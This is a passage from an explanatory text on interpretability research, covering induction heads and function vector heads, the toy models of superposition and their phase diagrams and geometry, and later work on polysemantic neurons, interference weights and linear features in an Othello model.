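The strongest challenge to the 2022 hypothesis came from research on few-shot tasks. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes attention heads whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding the representation for "give the opposite" to a model's activations can make the model produce antonyms without any examples. Only some of the heads involved were induction heads.

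Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 public models with up to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer taught the task, and inserted the head's average output. A head scored highly if this restored the model's probability for the correct answer.

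The strongest induction heads and the strongest function vector heads overlapped little or not at all, but a head that scored highly on one measure usually scored fairly highly on the other. Ablating induction heads could therefore also remove some function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

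The comparison slightly favours function vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks and induction heads for their behaviour on random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this problem. On the loss-based measure from 2022, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. Both papers could therefore be right about what they measured.

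Training histories suggest a link between the two mechanisms. In the Pythia models, a public series with saved checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started as induction heads, but the reverse did not occur. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction is a step toward the more complex function vector mechanism.

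### Training a model not to copy

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing a head from a finished model can't show whether an ability needed that head to develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, therefore intervened during training. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, but for one they ignored the loss on any token that completed a token pair already seen in the context. This excluded about 32 per cent of tokens and removed most of the incentive to copy.

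At the end of training, this model was 66 per cent less accurate than the ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80 per cent on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and it showed no sudden phase change. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying early in training.

The model was still capable of few-shot learning. Across 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of copying it, such as naming a capital, it averaged 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 for the ordinary model. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, it outscored the ordinary model by 22.1 per cent to 15.1. It also still developed function vector heads. The 2022 score got worse during training, which suggests that the score mostly measures copying. Even the ordinary model showed no sudden jump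 on tokens that copying couldn't predict.

These accuracies are low. Larger models might also develop differently, although a check at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Some prefix matching remained, so a little induction may still help. But the experiment makes it unlikely that few-shot learning depends on the phase change.

Function vectors may not be the whole explanation either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that some candidate function vector heads push against the correct answer. How much a model relies on induction also depends on how it was built. Kapl, Maile and colleagues studied models whose layers are duplicated during training or run several times in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026). At three billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot performance and the prediction of later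 tokens more in these models than in an ordinary transformer.

### What survives, and what it took to find out

Induction heads are common in transformers with at least two layers, form early and abruptly in ordinary training, and are responsible for much of a model's ability to continue repeated text. In small attention-only models, they account for nearly all in-context learning as measured by Olsson and colleagues' 2022 score. They clearly contribute in large models too, but nobody in this line of work has shown that they provide most of the improvement the score measures there. The evidence is now against the broader claim that they drive most few-shot learning in large models.

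The hypothesis began when Olah noticed the bump in the loss of a two-layer model, which was small enough to understand. The team already knew its induction heads well enough to suspect them. To find out whether larger models did the same, they needed a series of them with snapshots from training, which Anthropic had. By 2025, Yin and Steinhardt at the University of California, Berkeley could run the missing ablations on public models of up to 7 billion parameters. Şahin and colleagues still had to train their own models, because no public model had learned language with so little reward for copying.

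## Toy Models of Superposition and why networks store more features than dimensions

The group could explain some attention heads from their weights, but it still couldn't make sense of most neurons in the MLP layers of language models. It suspected the cause was superposition, which it had proposed in 2020 to explain how InceptionV1 spreads a car signal over dog neurons. The hypothesis is hard to test in a real network because nobody knows the network's true features and can check whether they outnumber its dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues made up the features and trained tiny networks with too few dimensions to give each feature its own.

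Two results from mathematics made it plausible that a network could store more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with m. Work on compressed sensing shows that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most of the numbers in the long list are zero. Neither result shows whether gradient descent would find such a solution using an ordinary network layer.

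Elhage and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a feature. Counting any function of the input would include mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only properties that people understand would exclude those that a network has learned but people don't yet understand. They defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. The toy inputs accordingly stand for the neurons of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature.

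### The experiment

Each input x is a list of n features. Feature x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The i-th column of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product W_i·W_j, which gives the amount of feature j that leaks into the output for feature i. Training minimises the squared error

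L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x_i′)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. Importance varies because real features differ in usefulness. A network that has to tell dog breeds apart gains a lot from a floppy-ear detector and very little from most other features.

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. This linear model represents only the m most important features, each in its own dimension, however sparse the data are.

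With the ReLU, the number of features a network stores depends on how sparse they are. In one example, a network has two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When all the features are always active, it stores the two most important ones at right angles, as the linear model does. At 80 per cent sparsity it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger networks behave in the same way, and superposition starts with the less important features and reaches the most important ones only as the data becomes sparser.

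### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features of importance 1, one dimension and no bias, and one can work it out by hand. The density p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is active. The square of a feature averages p/3, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3.

The network could drop one feature by setting W = [1, 0]. It then reproduces x₁ perfectly and always outputs zero for x₂, which gives an average loss of p/3.

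The model could also store the features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1], which Elhage and colleagues call the antipodal solution. The single hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is zero, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, both correct. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. Both features are active with probability p², and when they are, the square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the total loss is 2 × p²/6 = p²/3.

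Finally, the network could merge the features with W = [1, 1]/√2. Both outputs are then the average of x₁ and x₂, and the loss is p/3 − p²/4.

| Solution | Cost | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature | p/3 | 0.0167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Antipodal | p²/3 | 0.0008 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Merge | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.0160 | 0.104 | 0.083 |

At a density of p = 0.05, the antipodal solution is 20 times better than dropping a feature. Above p = 4/7, merging is the best of the three. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found the merged solution and described it in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. They replied that they hadn't realised it could occur without correlated features. Merging beats dropping only when the network has no bias. With a bias, a network that drops x₂ can output the feature's average value, p/2, instead of zero, which reduces its loss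 to p/3 − p²/4.

The antipodal solution works only because of the ReLU. Without it, the outputs would be x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and the loss would be 2p/3, twice the loss from dropping a feature.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the antipodal case with features that are either 0 or 1. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are, while the ReLU readout explains about 95 per cent at a density of 0.05. A researcher who tested for a feature with a linear probe could therefore easily underestimate how well the network represents it.

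### Feature benefit and interference

For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues grouped the loss by the number of active features:

L = (1−S)ⁿ L_n + … + (1−S)Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + Sⁿ L₀

Here L_k adds up the losses for every possible choice of k active features. When the data are very sparse, only L₀ and L₁ matter much, and L₀ just penalises positive biases. If the active feature has the value 1, L₁ becomes

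Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_i≠j I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)²

The first sum, which Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit, shrinks as the network represents more features. The second sum is interference, the error that arises when an active feature makes other features look active too.

In the linear model, interference adds I_j (W_j·W_i)² to the loss, so a negative overlap between two directions raises the loss as much as a positive one of the same size. Storing more than m features never lowers the loss in that model. With the ReLU, a negative overlap pushes the inactive feature's output below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is the correct value. Negative interference therefore adds no loss as long as only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, though it weakens the real signal a little.

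Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show both the benefit and the limit of superposition. Each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only one feature is active, with a positive value t, the numbers before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the network recovers the input perfectly. But if all three features have the same value, their directions cancel out and the hidden layer is the same as for an all-zero input, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

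*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) derives a closed formula for the expected loss when every input has exactly one active feature.

### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues next asked when a network ignores a feature, when it stores the feature in superposition and when it gives the feature its own dimension. They again used two features and one dimension. They kept the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, along with the density of both. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. They then compared the results with a theoretical diagram based on three solutions, in which the network stores only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions.

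The boundaries follow from the arithmetic above. If the second feature has importance I, dropping it costs I·p/3, dropping the first costs p/3, and the antipodal solution costs (1 + I)p²/6. Without a bias, the antipodal solution is best when

p < 2I/(1 + I) and p < 2/(1 + I)

When two features are equally important, storing both in one dimension is better than dropping one, as long as the density is below 1. When one feature is ten times as important as the other, storing both is better only if the density is below about 0.18. Otherwise it's better to give the more important feature the whole dimension.

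At each boundary two loss curves cross, so the best weights change abruptly though the loss doesn't jump. The trained networks showed the same three regions, with some blurring where they met. McGrath's exact calculation shows that the best weights change smoothly with sparsity in part of the diagram, which explains the blurring. The theoretical diagram is therefore a simplification, and it also leaves out his merged solution.

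### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

The most surprising results came from networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The squared length of a feature's weight vector is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of these squared lengths roughly counts the represented features. Elhage and colleagues divided 30 by this sum to get the number of dimensions per feature. This number stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities, although they had expected it to fall steadily as they made the data sparser.

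To find out why, they defined the dimensionality of a single feature:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The denominator measures how much all the features, including feature i itself, use its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has D_i = 1. In an antipodal pair, both features use the direction fully, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the triangle, the denominator is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, which gives 2/3. When the team plotted every feature, the values clustered at a few such fractions, each corresponding to a shape.

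| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D_i | Positive interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | No |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | No |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | Yes |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Yes |

Geometry helps explain why 1/2 is so common. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlaps with one another, and antipodal pairs at right angles reach this number. They are therefore the densest arrangement in which interference causes no error when only one feature is active. Tighter arrangements, such as a pentagon, create some positive interference, which the network has to reduce with negative biases.

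These shapes also appear in the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. If the network represents a fixed number of equally important features with directions of length 1 and no bias, feature benefit is constant and training only has to minimise interference. Interference then acts like repulsion between points on a sphere, although the energy formula is different.

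The match isn't exact. Five electrons on an ordinary sphere form two pyramids joined at a triangular base. Elhage and colleagues found features with dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, and no cluster at the 3/5 per feature that this shape would suggest, because the shape consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to each other. Features in separate parts of such an arrangement don't interfere, which makes it less likely that several errors add up.

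The features' dimensionalities tend to add up to about m, and Shi and colleagues show that the sum cannot exceed m. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy models come close to this limit, and proves that at the limit the features divide into separate subspaces and are evenly spread within each one.

Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and probably depended partly on their particular model. Later work supports this caution. Shi and colleagues report that in a similar model with a quadratic output, developed at Redwood Research, features tend to share one large block of dimensions instead of forming small shapes.

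### Unequal and correlated features

Real features differ in how often they occur. To see how this affects their geometry, Elhage and colleagues took five features arranged as a pentagon and varied how often one of them occurred. The others moved away from this feature as it became more common and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

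Features also tend to occur together, as fur, ears and eyes do in photographs. The team imitated this with sets of features that were always active at the same time. When there was room, the networks stored these features at right angles, because features that are often active together would otherwise interfere often. With less room, the networks placed them side by side, and with still less, merged them into a single direction, (a + b)/√2. Features that never occurred together usually ended up in opposite directions.

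In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, each set was almost free of superposition when considered on its own. This could be useful for interpretability, because a researcher who studied only one kind of input might be able to use simpler methods. However, Elhage and colleagues pointed out that claims about safety have to hold for every kind of input.

Correlations between features can also change the effect of interference. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes between overlapping features that a linear decoder can recover and those that need a nonlinear decoder. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, interference in models with correlated features can help with reconstruction, and the features can form clusters and circles similar to those found in language models. The original picture of interference as noise the network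 has to filter out is therefore incomplete.

### Sudden jumps during training

The shapes also formed in steps. In one network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, Elhage and colleagues tracked each feature's dimensionality during training. Some features stayed at one value for a while, then jumped to another, sometimes swapping places, and the loss dropped when they jumped. The team suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models are the sum of many small jumps like these.

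Toy Models of Superposition offered only a few examples and called this part a detour. McGrath suggested a mechanism. Even with two features and one dimension, the loss can have two minima, and the better one can be harder for gradient descent to reach. A network might therefore settle into one arrangement and later jump to the other.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give a wrong answer. Superposition offers one explanation for why such changes exist. Without superposition, the output for the first feature depends only on that feature, so its row in WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the row looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small number. An attacker can then change many unrelated features slightly so that the small errors add up in the same output.

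The definition of dimensionality implies how strong this effect should be. If we ignore the ReLU and assume directions of length 1, an input change of size λ can shift output i by up to λ/√D_i. The squared error is then proportional to 1/D_i, the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with changes up to a tenth of the average input's size. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

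The team also trained networks to resist adversarial attacks. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks 80 per cent as large as the input. The team was reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there were already good explanations that didn't involve it.

Later work supports a causal link. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from three experiments, in toy models and the image classifier ResNet18, that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that the problem rarely shows on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once in natural data, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur there.

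### When the hidden layer has neurons

The networks so far have no ReLU in the hidden layer, so that layer has no privileged basis. Rotating W changes the hidden activations but not WᵀW, so the outputs stay the same. A rotation can also make one unit respond to several features, so a unit that does this isn't proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored at right angles in two dimensions. After a 45-degree rotation, both units respond to both features, but there are still only two features and they don't interfere.

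To study polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. Whether a neuron represented one feature or several depended on how often the features were active. When they were active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were active somewhat less often, the three most important features kept their own neurons while the next three shared the remaining two. When they were active 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

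This model has a serious flaw, because the hidden ReLU doesn't help it copy its input. Where possible, the network learns positive biases, which make the neurons behave as if the ReLU weren't there. The team needed a task that requires the ReLU.

### Computing in superposition

They chose the absolute value, which turns −0.6 into 0.6 and leaves 0.6 unchanged. Two neurons can compute it exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

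The features now took values between −1 and 1 when active, and the network had separate weights for input and output. With three features and six neurons, it learned this solution. Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features at two neurons each.

At densities of 0.3 and above, each neuron represented one feature. At 0.1, a few neurons represented several, and at 0.001 all of them did. The networks were computing approximate absolute values for more features than they could have by giving each feature two neurons of its own. This matters because a network that could only store features in superposition would have to unpack them before using them.

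The team worked out part of the mechanism in one network. One neuron has an input weight of 2 for feature a and −1/2 for feature b, with output weights of 1/2 and 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the correct strength, since 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 1/2 × 2 = 1. But b's output gets more interference, because a leaks into it at a strength of 2 × 2 = 4, while b leaks into a's output at only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. When a would cause a false signal in b's output, a second neuron strongly inhibits that output, pushing it below zero so that the final ReLU sets it to zero.

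The absolute value is a very simple function, and each output depends on only one input. Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether the result was typical of computation in superposition. Theory suggests that computing results takes much more room than storing them. For one family of sparse yes-or-no tasks described by Shi and colleagues, a layer can store a number of results that grows exponentially with its width m, but a network of that width can compute at most about m²/log m of them.

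### How many features can fit

Compressed sensing gives a limit on superposition. To recover a list of n numbers of which at most k are non-zero, a method needs at least

m ≥ C·k·log(n/k)

measurements, where C is a constant. Elhage and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to their network if it recovers every such input accurately and W preserves the lengths of sparse inputs well enough. With a fixed density p, the number of active features is about pn, so the condition becomes

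m ≥ C·n·p·log(1/p)

At a given density, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially, but the network can't use them all for features because it must handle many features being active at once. When features are rare, the limit still allows many more features than dimensions. If C were 1, it would allow about 22 features per dimension at a density of 0.01 and about 145 at 0.001.

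Trained networks often don't meet the theorem's conditions, since they ignore some features to recover others. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied this with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 are active on average. Narrow networks ignored some features, even though all the features were alike. As width increased, the share of represented features rose continuously to 100 per cent. The width needed to represent every feature grew in proportion to k·log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k the average number active, just as in compressed sensing. At every width tested in this setting, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

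### The argument from listing all features

The group cared about superposition mainly because of safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to show that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Tests can't show this, but a complete list of a model's features would let researchers make claims about all of them, which would be a large step towards showing that certain kinds of circuits don't exist. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

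Finding a deception feature on the list would prove little, because a capable model probably needs to represent deception to understand the world. The useful claim would be that no such feature plays a part in certain circuits.

In a network with a privileged basis and no superposition, one could list all the features by going through the neurons. With superposition, one needs the feature directions. Given those, one can use compressed sensing to expand a layer's activations into those of a larger, imagined network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that lists all the features a solution to superposition.

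This plan assumes that a complete list exists. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argues that the plan depends on a strong version of the idea that networks consist of features with their own directions. According to the essay, weaker versions are probably true but the strong version is probably false. If some of what a network computes doesn't consist of such features, checking every item on the list would miss it.

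Claims about circuits also require reliable weights between features, and superposition affects those weights, so finding all the features would solve only part of the problem. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe weights that result from interference. They had come to see these weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model in general, rather than its behaviour on a single example.

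### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues considered training networks without superposition, finding the feature directions in ordinary networks, and combining the two. They thought each approach would work if a worse model were acceptable, but all three looked very difficult for large language models.

Superposition can be removed from a toy model simply by adding a penalty on the size of the hidden activations to the loss, which makes the network drop its less important features. In a language model this could hurt performance, because so many useful features are rare. For example, models had learned information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

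Avoiding superposition might hurt performance less in a network with many more neurons that uses only some of them at a time. Mixture-of-experts models do roughly this by dividing their neurons into blocks and running only a few blocks for each token. Elhage and colleagues suggested that such models should have less superposition, since they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. In a comment on the paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported training toy models with one feature per neuron, in some cases apparently without any loss of performance.

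The second approach leaves the network unchanged and searches for directions that explain its activations as sums of a few features each. Mathematicians already had methods for this, known as sparse coding or dictionary learning. This approach can't harm the model, but nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. The scale was also daunting, because a large model might have millions of neurons, need billions of tokens of data, and contain a thousand or more times as many features as neurons. Anthropic later put most of its effort into this approach.

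A combined approach could first reduce superposition slightly and then look for the remaining directions. Elhage and colleagues argued that the first step should hardly affect performance, because training should settle on the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, and the loss curve is almost flat near a minimum. The argument doesn't show that a small reduction would make the directions much easier to find.

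The sharp boundaries in the phase diagram encouraged the researchers because they implied that superposition could disappear completely in some conditions. But those conditions depend largely on how common and how important the features are in the data. Designers of a language model can't make rare facts common, although they can penalise superposition.

### What the authors expected to generalise

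Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition and a mix of neurons with one meaning and neurons with several. They thought the link to adversarial examples might carry over too, but they were much less sure about the geometry and the jumps during training.

Elhage and colleagues had indirect evidence of superposition in real networks. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer, as the toy models would predict. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are extremely polysemantic, perhaps because this layer has to distinguish rare cases such as the German word "die" from the English one. But polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Shi and colleagues describe research in which random starting weights produced them even when the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. In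 2022, Elhage and colleagues still listed a statistical test for superposition among their open questions.

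## How well the toy model describes real networks

Some findings in *Toy Models of Superposition* were strange enough that a reader might suspect a bug. Elhage and colleagues published the paper with comments from outside researchers, several of whom had repeated the experiments with their own code, working from the description in an early draft.

| Researchers | What they reproduced |
|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan, Redwood Research | All plots of the basic results and the phase diagrams, and the plot in which equally important features stay at half a dimension each |
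| Tom McGrath, DeepMind | The basic results and the phase diagrams |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, OpenAI | Plots similar to those of the basic results, the dimensionality of features and the sudden jumps during training |
| Spencer Becker-Kahn, Future of Humanity Institute | Some of the main graphs of the basic results, and plots from very small models that fit the findings on geometry and training |
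| Marius Hobbhahn, University of Tübingen | The basic results and the experiments on polysemantic neurons in a hidden layer with a ReLU |

None of the people who reproduced results listed the adversarial attacks or the absolute-value network among them. Tom Henighan and Olah, two of the original authors, added that the clean shapes appear more often when more features have to fit in the same space and when training lasts longer.

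A bug is therefore unlikely, at least in the core results, but this doesn't establish that real networks behave the same way. The first follow-up papers showed that much depends on the set-up.

### Dimensions as a budget

Sachan had noticed that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) explained when features share dimensions by treating the dimensions as a limited resource. A feature's "capacity" C_i is the same quantity as its dimensionality in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and the capacities of all features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

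In the best allocation, a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, the network could lower its loss by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets a whole dimension if its gain from extra capacity stays above that common level all the way to C_i = 1, and gets nothing if its gain is below that level even at C_i = 0. Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each increase in capacity lowers the loss more than the last, the network does best by giving some features a full dimension and ignoring the rest.

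Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that has to compute something instead of copying its input. The target is a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, and the network has fewer neurons than features. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

L = (k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_i≠j (W_i·W_j)²

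Here k is the kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. The first sum measures how far each feature's weight is from the correct one. The second measures false links between features. As k rises, the first sum counts for more, so the network can afford more interference. Feature i shares its dimensions when

2λ/(k − 1) < v_i < λ

where λ is a threshold that depends on how many dimensions there are. If k is 3 or less, no value of v_i satisfies this and superposition doesn't occur. For a feature that is active with probability p and then takes a random value spread evenly around zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), so superposition becomes possible once p drops below 0.6. At p = 0.05, k is 36, and features share dimensions if their importance is between about 6 and 100 per cent of λ.

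This supports the original paper's claim that superposition can help with computing as well as storage, though only in an easy case. The network outputs a single number, so it never has to keep the results for different features separate.

In both toy models, sparsity encourages superposition and very unimportant features get no capacity. The models differ in many other ways. In the original model, a feature's capacity stays near 1/2 over a large part of the phase diagram, while in the quadratic model it changes smoothly. In the original model with six features and three dimensions, a feature also stays in superposition when it is orders of magnitude more important than the others, which the two-feature diagram doesn't suggest.

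These differences matter for interpreting neurons. If features form small groups, such as antipodal pairs, one can choose axes so that each neuron mixes only a few features. In the quadratic model, features form a single large block, so some neurons mix many features whichever axes one chooses.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) studied what happens when a network has more neurons than features. They used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 numbers. They then trained networks with a hidden layer of up to about 1,024 neurons to recover the features. To test each neuron, they activated the features one at a time and called the neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of its total response.

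Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates, but their neurons were very different. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues started training with all biases near −1. With biases that low, no neuron fires and the network can't learn, so they added a small penalty that pulled the biases back towards zero until neurons began to fire. They removed the penalty for the second half of training. This method reliably produced mostly monosemantic networks with no increase in loss. On a version of the absolute-value task, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, although the method worked less reliably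 there.

Jermyn and colleagues removed most of the mixing in the hidden neurons, but the 64 input numbers still held 512 features in superposition. The most monosemantic networks also kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which mainly adjusted the confidence of the network's output. Adding neurons required more computation, and simple attempts to reduce it by making the network sparse made the loss much worse.

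They found that the same task, with the same number of neurons and the same loss, allowed both monosemantic and polysemantic solutions, so polysemantic neurons may just reflect how training happened to go. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways neurons can have several meanings without superposition, such as nonlinear representations. Polysemantic neurons are therefore poor evidence that a network has more features than dimensions, although this inference is common.

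### Interference between weights

Superposition also affects the weights between features, as Olah and colleagues showed in their 2025 note on interference weights. They treated the original toy model as a very simple circuit that should pass each feature on unchanged. Ideally, each feature would connect to its own output with a weight of 1 and to every other output with a weight of 0. The network's actual weights are the entries of WᵀW. If five features are represented by unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, each connects to its own output with a weight of 1, to its two neighbours' outputs with a weight of 0.31, and to the remaining two with a weight of −0.81. The four weights to other features' outputs carry signals but don't help the network pass features on unchanged.

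Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, from different random starts to see whether they could tell interference weights apart from useful ones. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in 2023 when it compared features from two small language models. The similarity is decent evidence that the toy model captures something about real networks. However, the comparison was by eye, and the toy networks looked most like the language models when the toy networks' training stopped early.

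In language models, useful and interfering weights also overlap in size, so one can't just ignore the small ones. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues needed a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and random connections between features. Even then, they couldn't keep all the properties they wanted until the end of training.

Researchers could identify useful weights by deleting each one in turn and measuring how much the loss rises. But two layers with ten million features each have 100 trillion possible connections, and the team worried that it would eventually need billions of features. Rules that need less computation, such as ranking weights by their average effect, looked promising in the toy model. Researchers may also be able to ignore interference weights when they study alignment. Olah and colleagues thought this fairly likely but weren't fully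 convinced.

### Does a feature have to be a direction?

The toy models assume that features are directions whose contributions add up. In the best-known test of this assumption, Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of *Toy Models*, and colleagues trained a transformer to predict moves in the board game Othello, using games made of random legal moves, and tested whether it kept track of the board. A small neural network could read the state of each square from the model's activations with high accuracy. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. Yet linear probes, which compute only weighted sums, couldn't recover the board. This looked like a clear case of a model using features that it didn't represent as directions.

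Olah argued that the features might still be linear if the model used different features from the ones researchers were looking for. Neel Nanda independently had the same idea and tested it, as he described in a comment printed by Elhage and colleagues. The model predicts moves for both players, and it represents a square as holding "my colour" or "the opponent's colour" instead of black or white. A linear probe could read this representation, and changing the activations along the probe's directions changed the model's moves accordingly.

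The original linear probes failed because a square's color depends on the product of two values. Let m be 1 if the player to move holds the square and −1 if the opponent does, and let c be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The square is black when m × c = 1 and white when m × c = −1. No weighted sum of m and c equals their product, even if the model represents both linearly.

The prediction went against the available evidence and could easily have failed, so its success supports the hypothesis more strongly than another example of an interpretable direction would. But the case also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, because when a linear probe fails, someone can always suggest that the model uses other features. That suggestion would have been just an excuse here if it had not led to a specific set of features and a successful experiment.

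Networks could in principle store information in a way that doesn't add up at all. Elhage and colleagues give the example of packing two numbers x and y, both between 0 and 1, into one number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 3, x = 0.7 and y = 0.4, t is (2 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8. To decode it, one multiplies by 3 to get 2.4. The whole part shows that x is at least 2/3, and the fraction gives y exactly. A network can only approximate the sudden jumps that this requires, but even a rough approximation stores two dense features more accurately than keeping one of them or their average. Elhage and colleagues still doubted that trained networks do this widely.

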